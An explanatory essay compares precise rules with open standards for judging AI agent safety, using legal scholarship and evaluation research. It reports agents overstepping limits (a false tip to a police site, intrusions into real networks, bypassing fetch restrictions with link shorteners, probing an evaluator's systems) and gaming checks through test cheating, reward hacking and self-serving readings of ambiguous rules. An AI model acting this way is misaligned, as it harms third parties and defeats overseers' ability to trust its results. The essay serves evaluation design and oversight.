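# Published rules or discretionary standards for judging the safety of AI agents

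## What assessors of AI agents decide, and the forms their criteria can take

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools, for example to browse the web or run code. Companies use agents to write software, handle customer complaints, do research and operate desktop programs. Since an agent can take actions such as deleting a file or submitting a form, somebody has to judge whether it behaves safely. The assessor may be the developer's team, an outside evaluator, a regulator or a court.

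Assessors must decide how to write their criteria, each of which is a single requirement that the agent or its developer must meet. A developer can learn exactly what will pass from a precise, published criterion, but a developer or an agent can also game it, meaning satisfy its wording while defeating its purpose. A loosely worded criterion is harder to game but leaves far more to the assessor's judgment. Lawyers have argued for decades about the same choice, which they call rules versus standards.

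### The parts of an assessment

Much of the evidence about agents comes from tests, usually called evaluations. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines useful terms for them in *Demystifying evals for AI agents*. A task is a single test with defined inputs and conditions for success. The agent attempts it in an environment, meaning the files, databases, websites and machines it can reach. Each attempt is a trial, and evaluators run several because an agent's behaviour varies from one to the next. The transcript is the complete record of a trial, including the agent's reasoning and every use of a tool. The outcome is the state of the environment when the agent finishes. It may not match what the agent says in the transcript. For example, an agent may report that it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation.

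A grader, which can be a program, a language model or a person, then scores some part of the transcript or the outcome. Programs are fast, cheap and reproducible, but they reject good solutions that do not match the expected pattern. A language model working from a rubric, which is a written list of what to reward or penalise, handles open-ended work better, but its scores vary between runs and evaluators have to calibrate it against people. Human experts remain the reference point, but they are slow and expensive. Anthropic's sample test for a customer-service agent combines exact and open requirements. The agent must verify the customer's identity, refund no more than 100, finish within ten turns and show empathy for the customer's frustration. A program can check the first three requirements, and a language model judges the empathy. Developers therefore have to choose between exact and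 open criteria even in a routine product test, before any regulator is involved.

To turn scores into a verdict, an evaluator can require the agent to satisfy every grader or set a threshold for a weighted total. The choice matters a lot for safety, because under a weighted total, good work elsewhere can offset a serious violation. The number of trials also matters if the agent must succeed on every one. An agent that succeeds on 75 per cent of its trials has only about a 42 per cent chance of succeeding on three in a row, so it will look much worse under that rule than if the assessor reports its average.

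Some assessors give their verdicts in words rather than numbers. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that Anthropic's deployed models would act on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic published the report with an internal review and an independent review by METR, an evaluation organisation.

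Developers use assessors' verdicts when deciding what to release and with which safeguards, and some company policies and EU law already contain thresholds that trigger further duties. Abdu and Jacobs (2026), in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, argue that evaluations are taking over decisions that would otherwise go through ordinary politics, such as which systems are safe to deploy. They also object that the companies selling AI play a key role in designing the evaluations, and that the same results are used as marketing and as evidence for or against regulation. If they are right, most people who read a safety criterion care what result it gives.

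### Rules and standards

Korobkin (2000), in *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form*, uses driving to illustrate the difference between rules and standards. A speed limit of 65 miles per hour is a rule, and a driver's speed alone determines whether the driver has broken it. A duty to drive "no faster than is reasonable" is a standard, and a court applying it has to consider the road, the light and the traffic to decide what speed was reasonable. Lawmakers fix the content of a rule before anyone drives, but they leave the content of a standard partly open until an adjudicator applies it to what a driver has already done. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, built an economic model on that difference, comparing the cost of working out the content in advance with the cost of doing so afterwards.

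(A standard in this legal sense is a different thing from the technical standards that bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization publish, many of which consist of what a lawyer would call rules.)

People who draft rules have to guess which cases will come up, and some guesses will be wrong. A rule is under-inclusive when it permits conduct that is contrary to its purpose. Korobkin illustrates this with an ordinance against noise above 100 decibels after ten at night. A reveller can comply with it while playing a stereo at 99 decibels beside an open window, six inches from a neighbour who is trying to sleep. The ordinance may even make matters worse by encouraging other revellers to turn their volume up to 99 decibels. A rule is over-inclusive when it forbids harmless or useful conduct, or requires conduct that does no good. An example is a regulation that requires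 every manufacturer of a product to install a particular safety device, including a manufacturer whose design makes the device useless.

Standards avoid these errors only if the adjudicator applies them well. A careless or partisan adjudicator will punish the wrong people under a standard too, and the mistake will be harder to spot than a misapplied speed limit. Some people who cannot tell what a standard forbids will also break it without knowing, and cautious ones will avoid conduct it allows.

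Criteria for evaluating agents can also be over-inclusive or under-inclusive, but it can be hard to tell which error has occurred without first saying whose purpose the criterion serves. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking task after finding a loophole in the airline's policy, but that the model had actually found a better solution for the user. If the criterion is meant to serve the user, it was over-inclusive because it ruled out a good result. An airline might instead consider its own policy under-inclusive, because it didn't prohibit something the airline wanted to prevent.

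Few criteria are purely rules or purely standards. If courts excuse enough speeding drivers for reasons nobody could have predicted, the speed limit begins to work like a standard. Precedent can also make a standard more like a rule. For example, a landlord may be required to provide a "habitable" flat, and a court may decide that a flat without heating is not habitable. If later courts treat that decision as settling the point, the standard now includes a rule that flats must have heating. Still, most criteria are recognizably closer to one form than the other.

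### Wording, publication and application

An assessor can decide separately how precisely to word a criterion, whether to publish it, and whether to make it binding on the people who apply it. Debates about "clear rules" and "discretion" often conflate these three choices.

In administrative law, the standard illustration of how wording matters is a policy on when airline pilots must retire. Diver's 1983 article *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* words the policy in three ways. The first bars anyone past their sixtieth birthday from flying commercial aircraft. The second bars anyone who poses "an unreasonable risk of an accident". The third uses tables that list every disqualifying combination of age, experience, blood pressure, eyesight and many other factors. The age limit is easy to understand, but it grounds many fit pilots and may leave some unfit ones in the air. The "unreasonable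 risk" version seems to follow the policy's purpose closely, but people will disagree about what it means. The tables are objective and may even be accurate, but they are laborious to use. Diver did not think exceptions would solve the problem. An exemption for pilots who are "reasonably healthy" makes the rule vague again, and one for pilots who can run five miles in 40 minutes is precise but tests the wrong thing.

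The age limit and the tables are both precise rules, though the age limit is a single line and the tables fill pages. Kaplow (2012), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, treats how detailed a law is and when someone supplies that detail as separate questions.

Whether a criterion is published is independent of how precisely it is worded. An evaluator might use a precise but secret criterion, programming the grader to fail any agent that tries more than three times to open a password-protected file and never disclosing that number. A regulator might instead publish the criterion that no agent may pose an unreasonable risk, which a developer could read and still not know whether its agent will pass. A secret rule still holds every developer to the same number. However, Kaplow expects people to conform more closely to rules when they can easily find out how the rules apply to what they are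 planning, and developers cannot do that with a rule they have not seen.

The remaining choice is whether a criterion is binding, so that meeting or missing it settles the verdict, or discretionary, so that the assessor may depart from it. Criteria of either kind can be precise or open. Diver cites a 1969 case in which a federal court ordered the Federal Communications Commission, the American broadcasting regulator, to consider requests for waivers from its rules on clear radio channels. The rules remained as precise as before, but a broadcaster could no longer predict the result from their wording alone. An open criterion can also be binding. For example, a regulator might have to refuse approval once it has found a risk unreasonable, however much judgment went into the finding.

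These choices affect one another in practice, because a rule that is often waived gradually becomes more like a standard. Distinguishing them still helps when something goes wrong. If a developer complains of unpredictable verdicts, the cause may be vague wording, a hidden threshold or an assessor who grants exceptions freely, and more exact wording would fix only the first of these.

### One criterion in two forms

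Almost any assessor would want an agent to stay within its authorised scope. Written as a rule, the criterion could be that the agent connects only to hosts (computers or sites it can reach over a network) on a fixed list. Written as a standard, it could be that the agent takes only actions that a reasonable principal (the person or organisation it works for) would have authorised. Two incidents from 2026 show where each version fails.

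On 18 July Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was working on an assignment to make up example tasks for randomly selected webpages and carry them out. It filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, and the police didn't know about it until Anthropic told them in October. Suppose a rule had restricted the agent to a fixed list of addresses consisting of the selected pages. The agent would have passed, because it never left the list. Yet no reasonable principal would have approved a false tip in a homicide case, and Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting a sensitive form on a real website among the things Claude should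 not have done. The harm came from what the agent did at a permitted address, which a list of addresses cannot restrict. A drafter could add a ban on submitting forms, but that would also fail agents for booking a table or renewing a library book.

The other incident is harder to judge by the standard. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which reports a review of 141,006 test runs, disclosed that three Claude models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations during exercises in breaking into simulated ones. The instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, which was false because of a misunderstanding with an outside partner, and they set no limits on where to look. A reasonable principal who knew the true facts would certainly not have authorised breaking into a stranger's network.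 But on the facts the agent had been given, attacking whatever it found looks like the assignment itself, and an assessor who takes that view will pass runs in which real organisations were broken into. With the fixed list, an assessor can fail any connection to a machine outside the exercise without deciding what the agent believed. However, in one of the exercises the fictional target shared its name with a real website, so a list that identified targets by name rather than by network address might have allowed the connection.

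Anthropic's account shows how much a judgment made under an open criterion can change. In July the company called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", where the harness is the software around the model. By September, according to Security Affairs' *A New Claude's Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm*, it was describing recklessness and biased reasoning, in which a model reads the evidence selectively so that it can carry on. Anthropic had tested models on replicas of the scenarios by then, so the later verdict may simply be better informed. Even so, a developer in July would have had little basis for predicting the verdict.

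The standard does distinguish between the three models, whereas the host list gives them all the same failing mark. One model kept going after recognising that the systems were real. Another correctly suspected they were real, then reasoned its way back to believing they were simulated. The newest stopped once it realised they were real. Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from three isolated incidents, but an assessor deciding which model to trust would surely want to know about these differences.

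### Predictability, fairness and resistance to gaming

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A host list is a fair proxy for authorised scope while nobody is trying to get round it. Once a developer trains an agent to pass the check, or the agent looks for a way around it, a clean record of connections is weaker evidence that the agent respects its limits. In October, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had used link-shortening services to get around restrictions in its webpage-fetching tool.

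To make criteria harder to game, assessors can judge an agent by the purpose of a rule rather than its wording. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) does this when judging whether a test measures what it should. It counts an unintended solution as cheating if it violates the evaluator's intent, even if the model broke no explicit rule. This makes the criteria less predictable, because the evaluator's intent is not fixed or visible beforehand, and a developer about to spend months on an agent has good reason to want criteria that are both.

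Neither rules nor standards are clearly fairer, in the sense of treating like cases alike. A rule applies the same criterion to every developer, but NIST points out that loopholes in a test effectively penalise models that stick more closely to the intent of their instructions, so a uniform rule can favour developers whose models exploit the loopholes. A standard lets assessors correct for this, but they must read it the same way to treat like cases alike. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) observes that interpreting rules in ordinary language consistently is hard even for people doing routine work. Publishing a criterion, such as a list of permitted hosts, lets honest developers check their agents before the test, but it also lets less honest ones find out which of those hosts will relay traffic to the rest of the internet.

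## Foreseeing how a criterion will be gamed

An assessor who wants a criterion to resist gaming has to identify the likely sources of gaming. An agent can game a criterion during the test by finding a way to pass that the assessor did not intend. A model can also learn to game a criterion in training. If a developer rewards it for satisfying a written rubric, it may get better at satisfying the rubric without getting better at the work. A developer can also game a criterion without changing the agent, by choosing the definitions, the test conditions and which results to publish.

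Each kind of gaming leaves different evidence. The transcript usually shows what an agent did during a test. Gaming learned in training shows up as a gap between graders' scores with the rubric and their scores without it. A developer's choices may not show up in either, so the assessor has to compare test conditions and ask what the developer left out.

### Cheating during tests

In 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that evaluates AI models, searched its old transcripts for cheating. Hamin and Edelman describe two kinds in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*. In solution contamination, the agent finds information that gives away the answer, such as a published walkthrough. In grader gaming, it exploits a flaw in the automatic scoring to get a high score without doing the task.

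*Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes how CAISI used language models to review transcripts because there were too many for people to read. Each reviewer received the transcript, the intended solution and a rubric of known cheating risks, with examples of what to count and what to ignore. It then gave a confidence score from 1 to 10. CAISI reported cases whose scores averaged at least 5, and people checked every instance of successful cheating.

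| Benchmark | Task | What the agents did instead | Share of logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Find a hidden string by solving a hacking puzzle | Searched the web for the answer (contamination) | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix a real bug in open-source software | Looked up a newer version of the code (contamination) | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix a real bug in open-source software | Disabled a check that the bug was triggering (grader gaming) | 0.2% |
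| CVE-Bench, internal version | Attack a server through a specified vulnerability | Crashed the server by other means (grader gaming) | 4.8% |

These shares are lower bounds and cover only the logs in which cheating produced a passing score. Failed attempts were much more common. CAISI found that every model it examined had tried to guess a Cybench answer at least once, and none guessed correctly. Some models edited the test files on SWE-bench Verified, but this had no effect because the scoring system restores those files before grading. The low rates are therefore partly due to well-built graders. The high rate on CVE-Bench seems to be largely due to a few badly built tasks, since several models found loopholes in the same ones.

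The figures also come from models that are now old. In a June 2026 audit, the coding software company Cursor used a model to review 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 Max on a related benchmark, SWE-bench Pro (cited in Rogero, 2026, *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*). The auditing model judged that in 63 per cent of the successful runs the agent had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out.

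In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published cheating rates for newer models in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. In the exercises, an agent has to break into a simulated system and find a hidden string. AISI counts an agent as cheating if it tries to take a shortcut by going outside the task's scope or doing something the rules forbid. A language model read each transcript and marked such actions. AISI revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms and tested it on cases that people had already identified, but it may still have missed some cheating.

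All five models that AISI tested tried to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports attempts in 14.1 per cent of runs for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475), 12.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4 for GPT-5.5, 9.1 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8 for Claude Mythos Preview. These rates are mostly far higher than CAISI's, but AISI counted attempts while CAISI counted successes. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results, and as far as it knows, cheating has not inflated any of those results.

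Cheating rates did not consistently rise or fall with model capability, and AISI thinks the details of each model's training matter more. An assessor therefore can't safely assume that a model's successor will cheat at the same rate.

Asking the agent is not much help either. When AISI questioned models about their cheating, the models described it as wrong less than half the time. They often called it permitted, and AISI allows that some of this may have been honest misunderstanding. A clearer rule would help with any misunderstanding, but it would do less about the cases AISI saw in which models considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead. The models' written reasoning often contained no warning. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.7 produced no reasoning for 87 per cent of its cheating actions, and in 40 per cent of GPT-5.6 Sol's cases the reasoning contained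 no sign of anything unauthorised.

The worst case arose because AISI had misconfigured an exercise, making it impossible to solve. The agent ended up running code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, and it failed only because AISI had secured them well.

### Convenient readings of ambiguous rules

An agent can also stay within the rules and pick whichever reading of them suits it. *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) tested this by giving models a goal that conflicted with an ambiguous instruction. In one test, the model acted as a tax agent told to keep the bill low. It had to apply a rule of the form "A and B or C", with no comma to show the grouping.

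Suppose a taxpayer who lives in Texas and is married or has donated to charity pays 30 per cent, and everybody else pays 10. An unmarried New Yorker who has donated owes 30 per cent if the donation is enough by itself, but 10 per cent if the rule applies only to Texans. The researchers then swapped the two rates and asked again. A model that always groups the words the same way gives the high rate once and the low rate once, so its average is 20 per cent. A model with a lower average is changing its reading to get the lower rate.

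The larger open models and the commercial ones consistently had results below the midpoint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet exploited the ambiguity most, but it was far from getting the low rate every time.

This doesn't show that the models were defying an intention they understood. When the researchers asked which outcome the government would prefer, many models answered the lower tax, and some reasoned that high rates depress the economy. Claude 3.7 Sonnet said the government would want the higher tax only 38 per cent of the time, and the largest Qwen model only 4 per cent.

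Two other tests give better evidence on that point. In a card game with the same kind of ambiguous rule, the three commercial models always identified that their opponent would want them to score fewer points, but they still tended towards the reading that gave them more. In the other test, a model was told to keep as many objects as it could, such as gold rings, and a user asked for "some" of them. Every large model identified that the user wanted more than one, but Llama 3.1 70B handed over only one object in 318 of 480 trials.

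The researchers gave the models the conflicting goal, so these results show what the models could do with a motive, but are little evidence of how often they would look for loopholes on their own. The models are also from 2024 and early 2025. One finding does favour careful drafting. When a rule had only one possible reading, the larger models nearly always applied it correctly, even when this worked against their goal. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 99.9 per cent of the unambiguous tax cases.

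Assessors could use the swapped-rates design to test their draft criteria. They would show a reader the same criterion twice, with the consequences reversed the second time, and see whether the reader interprets it differently. This should work whether the reader is a model or a member of a developer's compliance staff.

### What raises and lowers the rate

Two benchmarks from May 2026 measured how often models take shortcuts across a wider range of work. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on jobs such as cleaning data and searching logs, each with both an honest solution and a shortcut. The share of runs in which a model took a shortcut ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) used eight settings,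 five of which involved no coding. For example, a customer-service agent could send its feedback link mainly to friendly customers, and a sales agent could reach its quota by logging an invalid sale. Every leading model gamed most of the settings at least some of the time, with Grok 4 doing so most often and the Claude models least often.

Both studies link gaming to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever scored well. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share a base model, but R1-Zero's later training relied on reinforcement learning, and its exploit rate was 13.9 per cent, compared with 0.6 per cent for V3. Thaman cautions that their later training also differed in other ways. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning and found relative increases in gaming of between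 32 and 170 per cent. The average increase was much larger in the coding settings (301 per cent) than in the others (43 per cent), perhaps because so much of the training consists of coding tasks.

Agents also exploit shortcuts more often when tasks are harder, so a clean record on easy tasks is weak evidence of how an agent will behave on difficult ones. Thaman made versions of the tasks that needed more honest effort but offered the same shortcuts, and all 13 models exploited them more often. The rate for OpenAI's o3 rose from 11.8 to 19.6 per cent. The two Claude models went from zero to 1.8 and 1.2 per cent, changes too small to mean much individually.

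Thaman also joined tasks into chains, in which each step depends on the last, and the rate jumped at the fifth step, the first that the grader scores on data the agent cannot see. Thaman's explanation is that shortcuts become more attractive once an agent can no longer check its own work. If that's right, a hidden check may encourage some of the gaming it helps to catch, though longer chains are also harder in other ways.

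The most effective remedy in Thaman's study was to restrict file access, protect the grader and verify each step. Together, these measures cut the average exploit rate from 6.5 to 0.8 per cent, and the agents completed about as many tasks as before. An assessor who can remove an opportunity for gaming may not need to draft a rule against it. But Rogero describes agents that looked for another route as soon as evaluators closed one, and Thaman expects the gains from such measures to shrink as models improve.

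### What clearer instructions achieve

Telling an agent exactly what is forbidden sometimes greatly reduces cheating. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) uses coding tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so an agent can pass only by cheating. With loosely worded prompts, GPT-5 and o3 cheated on more than 85 per cent of one set of tasks. The strictest prompt reduced this to 1 per cent for GPT-5 and 33 per cent for o3. On a harder set, adapted from SWE-bench, the strict prompt reduced cheating much less, from 66 to 54 per cent for GPT-5 and from 55 to 50 per cent for Claude Opus 4.1.

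Other experiments support this. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), five models played puzzles such as Wordle under increasingly strict instructions. All five gamed less at each step, though the effect was smaller than the researchers had expected. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told models not to use the specific exploit available in each setting. Gaming almost disappeared in the sales setting but fell only slightly in the coding ones. They point out that assessors outside a laboratory won't know every possible exploit, so they can't write prohibitions this specific.

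The least encouraging results come from METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), which describes gaming on tasks that METR had tried out on people and models to make sure the instructions were clear. Rogero reproduces METR's results for different prompts. Agents gamed 80 per cent of runs under the original instructions and 70 per cent when told not to "reward hack". When told to use only methods that the task's designer probably intended, which is a standard in the legal sense, they gamed 95 per cent. These results don't establish that standards backfire. The percentages all move in steps of five or more, which suggests few runs behind each, and asking agents not to "cheat" made no difference.

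A published rule can also allow an agent to give up. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told agents in a data-entry task to skip anything they could not solve. The rate of invented answers fell to 7 per cent for Grok 4 and below 3 per cent for every other model. Similar permission worked less well in the coding settings. Still, such permission takes almost no effort to write, and AISI's unsolvable exercise suggests what can happen when an agent has no honest way to give up.

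CAISI has rewritten its instructions to agents in light of its log review. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* acknowledges that some of the old instructions had gaps, such as not telling agents to avoid online walkthroughs, and that others were too strict. One prohibited looking up any further information about a vulnerability, although CAISI thought it perfectly reasonable to download the software's source code. The new prompts are meant to state every rule that CAISI will enforce and no others, and they warn that solving a task by the wrong route counts as failure. They also reduced false alarms in CAISI's transcript review.

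This is a good argument for publishing precise rules against exploits an assessor already knows about, but a much weaker one for relying on precise rules against exploits the assessor doesn't know about.

### Training against a written rubric

Many developers now use rubrics to train models as well as to test them. The model answers a question several times, a grader scores each answer against the rubric, and reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to give answers like those that scored highest. This can go wrong when the grader makes mistakes or the rubric leaves out something important.

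Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a small model on medical and scientific questions and used three stronger models as an independent panel. With a weak grader, the model learned to exploit the grader's errors. The share of newly credited criteria that all three panel models rejected rose from 39 per cent early in the medical training to 65 per cent by the end. With a strong grader, that share stayed between 15 and 21 per cent.

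A strong grader did not correct the rubric's flaws, however. When the panel judged medical answers with the rubric, it preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of questions, but without the rubric it preferred the untrained model on 78.4 per cent. The trained model's answers had become more complete, but also less accurate, less relevant and much longer. In the rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues examined, 90.2 per cent of the weight rewarded an answer for containing something, and very little penalised errors or padding. *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (Xia, Xu and Shi, 2026) reports a related pattern, in which the total score rose while some of its components systematically fell.

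How an assessor adds up the criteria matters too. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a model trained on medical questions using a weighted total. The model's score for covering the listed points rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on doctor-written criteria that the researchers had kept out of training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In reply to "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for the case.

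The researchers then grouped the criteria without changing their wording, and gave an answer credit for a group only if it met every criterion in it. This recovered about a third of the loss, whereas making the answers 42 per cent shorter recovered almost none. The model had learned to exploit the weighted total, which lets points on some criteria make up for failures on others. Even the best version still scored well below the untrained model on the doctors' criteria.

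The researchers could detect the weakness before training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured how the reward changed. Naming an extra medical item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by 0.9 points, about as much as paraphrasing an answer changed it. An assessor could try the same exercise on a draft safety rubric by removing the key action from a good transcript and checking whether the score falls.

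Training on a rubric does not always end this way. In the same study, writing improved by 16 points, though the researchers could not say why. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) reports gains in a retrieval task that held up when two judges from other model families scored the answers without the rubric. Models also fail to exploit some flaws in graders. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of work on grader errors, describes an experiment in which researchers planted eight biases in graders. Models learned to exploit six of them, after 68 to 478 training steps, but never exploited the other two.

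Most of these experiments used language models as the independent judges, and none trained an agent on a safety rubric. The problem would probably carry over, because a safety rubric that mainly rewards visible signs of caution, such as warnings and requests for confirmation, can be gamed in the same way. An assessor can check for this by adapting the method in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), which scores a model at regular intervals with both the training grader and a stronger grader from another family. A widening gap between the two scores suggests gaming, while a constant gap may only reflect a grader's bias.

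Training that rewards gaming can also override the rules a model starts with. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) compared a model given its rules as plain assignments with one whose rules were grounded in values. After training that rewarded gaming, the model with plain assignments gamed 52 per cent of a set of impossible coding tasks, compared with 13 per cent for the model with values. After ordinary coding training, the model with plain assignments gamed less, at 0.5 per cent compared with 6.4 per cent, so the study gives no simple reason to prefer either kind of rule.

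### Choices the developer makes

A developer that runs its own tests can change the result without any misconduct by the agent, most easily through its choice of definitions. On Cybench, some models tried to guess the answer in most of their attempts, and they always failed. Without misdescribing the transcripts, a developer could report a very high cheating rate for those models by counting attempts, or leave the guessing out entirely by counting only successes.

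Test conditions leave just as much room for gaming. The strictest prompt in *ImpossibleBench* did not significantly change models' performance on the original tasks, so a developer could use it to report a 1 per cent cheating rate without sacrificing performance, even if its customers write looser prompts. Internet access also affects scores. According to CAISI's *Background*, scores fell by about 15 per cent when Scale AI, another evaluator, blocked a site that hosted many of the answers. CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while others ran it without, and learned this only from reading their transcripts.

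*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* notes that published work on rubric training normally reports only the coverage score. Its medical model improved by that measure, so a reader who saw only that score would not have known that the model did worse on the doctors' criteria.

None of this shows that a developer has picked conditions to look safe, although commercial pressure gives it a reason to interpret a threshold in its own favour. An assessor can limit this discretion by deciding before the test whether attempts count, which prompt and tools the agent gets, how hard the tasks are and which results the developer must disclose. CAISI wants benchmark developers to document the permitted tools and the rules, and it encourages evaluators to share transcripts. When users discovered that agents running SWE-bench could find future fixes in a project's version history, outsiders used the public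 archive of past runs to work out how much the loophole had affected the rankings.

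## Choosing a rule or a standard for each criterion

Once an assessor has some idea of how agents and developers will game a criterion, the next step is to compare the costs of a rule and a standard. In Kaplow's economic model, a rule usually costs more to write. A standard usually costs more to apply, because people have to work out what it requires before they act, and an adjudicator has to work it out again when judging what they did. If the same question keeps coming up, answering it once in a rule is cheaper.

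### The break-even point

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a rule on an agent's network access takes 400 hours to draft and 2 hours to apply in each assessment, while a standard on the same subject takes 40 hours to draft and 20 to apply. Over *n* assessments, the rule takes 400 + 2*n* hours and the standard takes 40 + 20*n*. The rule takes 360 more hours to draft but saves 18 hours per assessment, so the two break even at 360/18 = 20 assessments. The standard takes 140 hours for five assessments and 2,040 for 100, compared with 410 and 600 for the rule.

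The count should include every time someone has to work out whether an agent meets the criterion. A developer that checks its agent weekly will make more than 20 checks within five months, even if the outside assessor checks only once a year.

For a rule to save time, the cases also have to be alike. Korobkin points out that one standard can cover varied disputes that would otherwise need many different rules. If the 100 assessments fall into ten kinds and each kind needs its own 400-hour rule, the rules take 4,200 hours, about twice as many as the standard. Rules also save less time when models change, because an assessor who must redraft a rule for each generation can spread the drafting time only over the assessments between revisions.

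A little evidence suggests that real agencies behave this way. Diver compared how four American agencies set penalties, and the one with the most cases, the Mine Safety and Health Administration, had the clearest penalty criteria. Diver also notes that the work of drafting includes getting people to agree, which is harder when a precise number exposes their disagreements. So a committee may choose the word "reasonable" because its members could not settle on anything else.

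Language models may change this calculation more than any of the factors above. If a model applies the standard and people only spot-check its verdicts, an assessment might take 3 hours instead of 20. The rule would then save only one hour per assessment, and the break-even point would rise from 20 assessments to 360. This assumes that the model judges about as well as the experts it replaces, which is doubtful for weak graders because other models readily learn to exploit their mistakes.

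### Adding the cost of gaming

The calculation so far leaves out gaming. Let *g* be the extra loss, in hours, that the assessor expects per assessment because some agents will pass by gaming the rule. The rule then saves only 18 − *g* hours per assessment, and the break-even point is 360/(18 − *g*) assessments.

| Extra gaming loss per assessment under the rule | Assessments needed to break even |
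|---|---|
| 0 hours | 20 |
| 9 hours | 40 |
| 12 hours | 60 |
| 15 hours | 120 |
| 18 hours or more | Never |

The rule would lose an extra 9 hours per assessment on average if, for example, 5 per cent of assessments wrongly passed a gamed run and each mistake did as much harm as losing 180 hours of work. If 10 per cent did, the rule would not be worth using, however often the assessor applied it.

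The estimate of gaming matters more than the estimate of drafting time. An assessor who puts the extra loss from gaming at 12 hours expects to break even at 60 assessments. The break-even point rises to 75 assessments if drafting takes 90 hours longer than planned, and to 120 if the extra loss is 15 hours instead of 12.

The term can also be negative, because assessors make mistakes with standards too. If the loss from those mistakes is 6 hours more per assessment than the loss from the rule's failures, the break-even point falls to 15.

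### Rare cases that somebody can choose to create

The same reasoning seems to justify leaving rare cases out of a rule. Suppose covering a rare case would take another 50 hours of drafting, the case comes up in one assessment in 1,000, and each wrong verdict wastes 100 hours. Over 100 assessments, the expected loss from omitting the case is 10 hours, less than the 50 needed to cover it, so a sensible drafter leaves it out.

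An objection to this comes from tax law, where taxpayers can see what a rule omits and rearrange their affairs to fall into the gap (David Weisbach, *Formalism in the Tax Law*, 1999). *Double Blind Lawmaking and Other Comments on Formalism in the Tax Law* (1999), Levmore's reply to Weisbach, summarises the danger as the uncommon becoming common, so that a slightly under-inclusive rule becomes a grotesquely under-inclusive one. If the odd case now comes up in 5 per cent of assessments, the expected loss is 500 hours. The drafter's mistake was to measure how common the case was before anybody had a reason to create it, since a rare case is safe to ignore only if nobody can bring it about on purpose.

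Whether the objection applies to AI agents depends on who controls how often a case arises. An assessor who writes the test tasks decides how often two customers share a name or a website returns a damaged file. The agent can't make these cases more frequent, so a rule for the test can leave them out. But the agent chooses its own actions. Hardly anyone uses a translation site to read a blocked page, so a drafter might put one on a list of permitted hosts without considering that use. An agent that needs the blocked page has a reason to try it. Claude used link shorteners in a similar way to get around its webpage-fetching tool.

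Agents may exploit gaps in a rule faster than taxpayers do. Restructuring a company costs money and requires advice, whereas an agent can try another route in seconds. Reinforcement learning can make an agent repeat a loophole it found by chance, and several models independently found the same loopholes in CAISI's badly built tasks. But two Claude models took no shortcuts in the ordinary version of Thaman's tasks, so the assessor shouldn't assume that every agent will find and use every gap. Before adopting a rule, the assessor can have several agents work under the draft, with a reward for passing, and count how often the supposedly rare cases appear. The calculation should use that rate instead of the one observed before the rule existed.

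Levmore is not sure that planning around rules is a serious problem even in tax. A government could prevent it by hiding a rule's exact content until taxpayers had acted. If that seems unlikely to be an improvement, Levmore suggests, then perhaps the planning is annoying but not terribly wasteful. This is less reassuring for safety criteria, because a tax authority that closes a loophole next year will have lost some revenue, but an agent that met a safety criterion through a loophole may already be running in a hospital or a bank.

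### When only the developer knows the cost of complying

An assessor setting a requirement often doesn't know how much it will cost developers to meet. *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information* (Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser, 2014) shows that this can favour a standard. A regulator writing a rule has to guess the costs in advance. If it uses a standard instead, firms act first, and the regulator can infer something about their costs from their actions before settling on a requirement for everyone.

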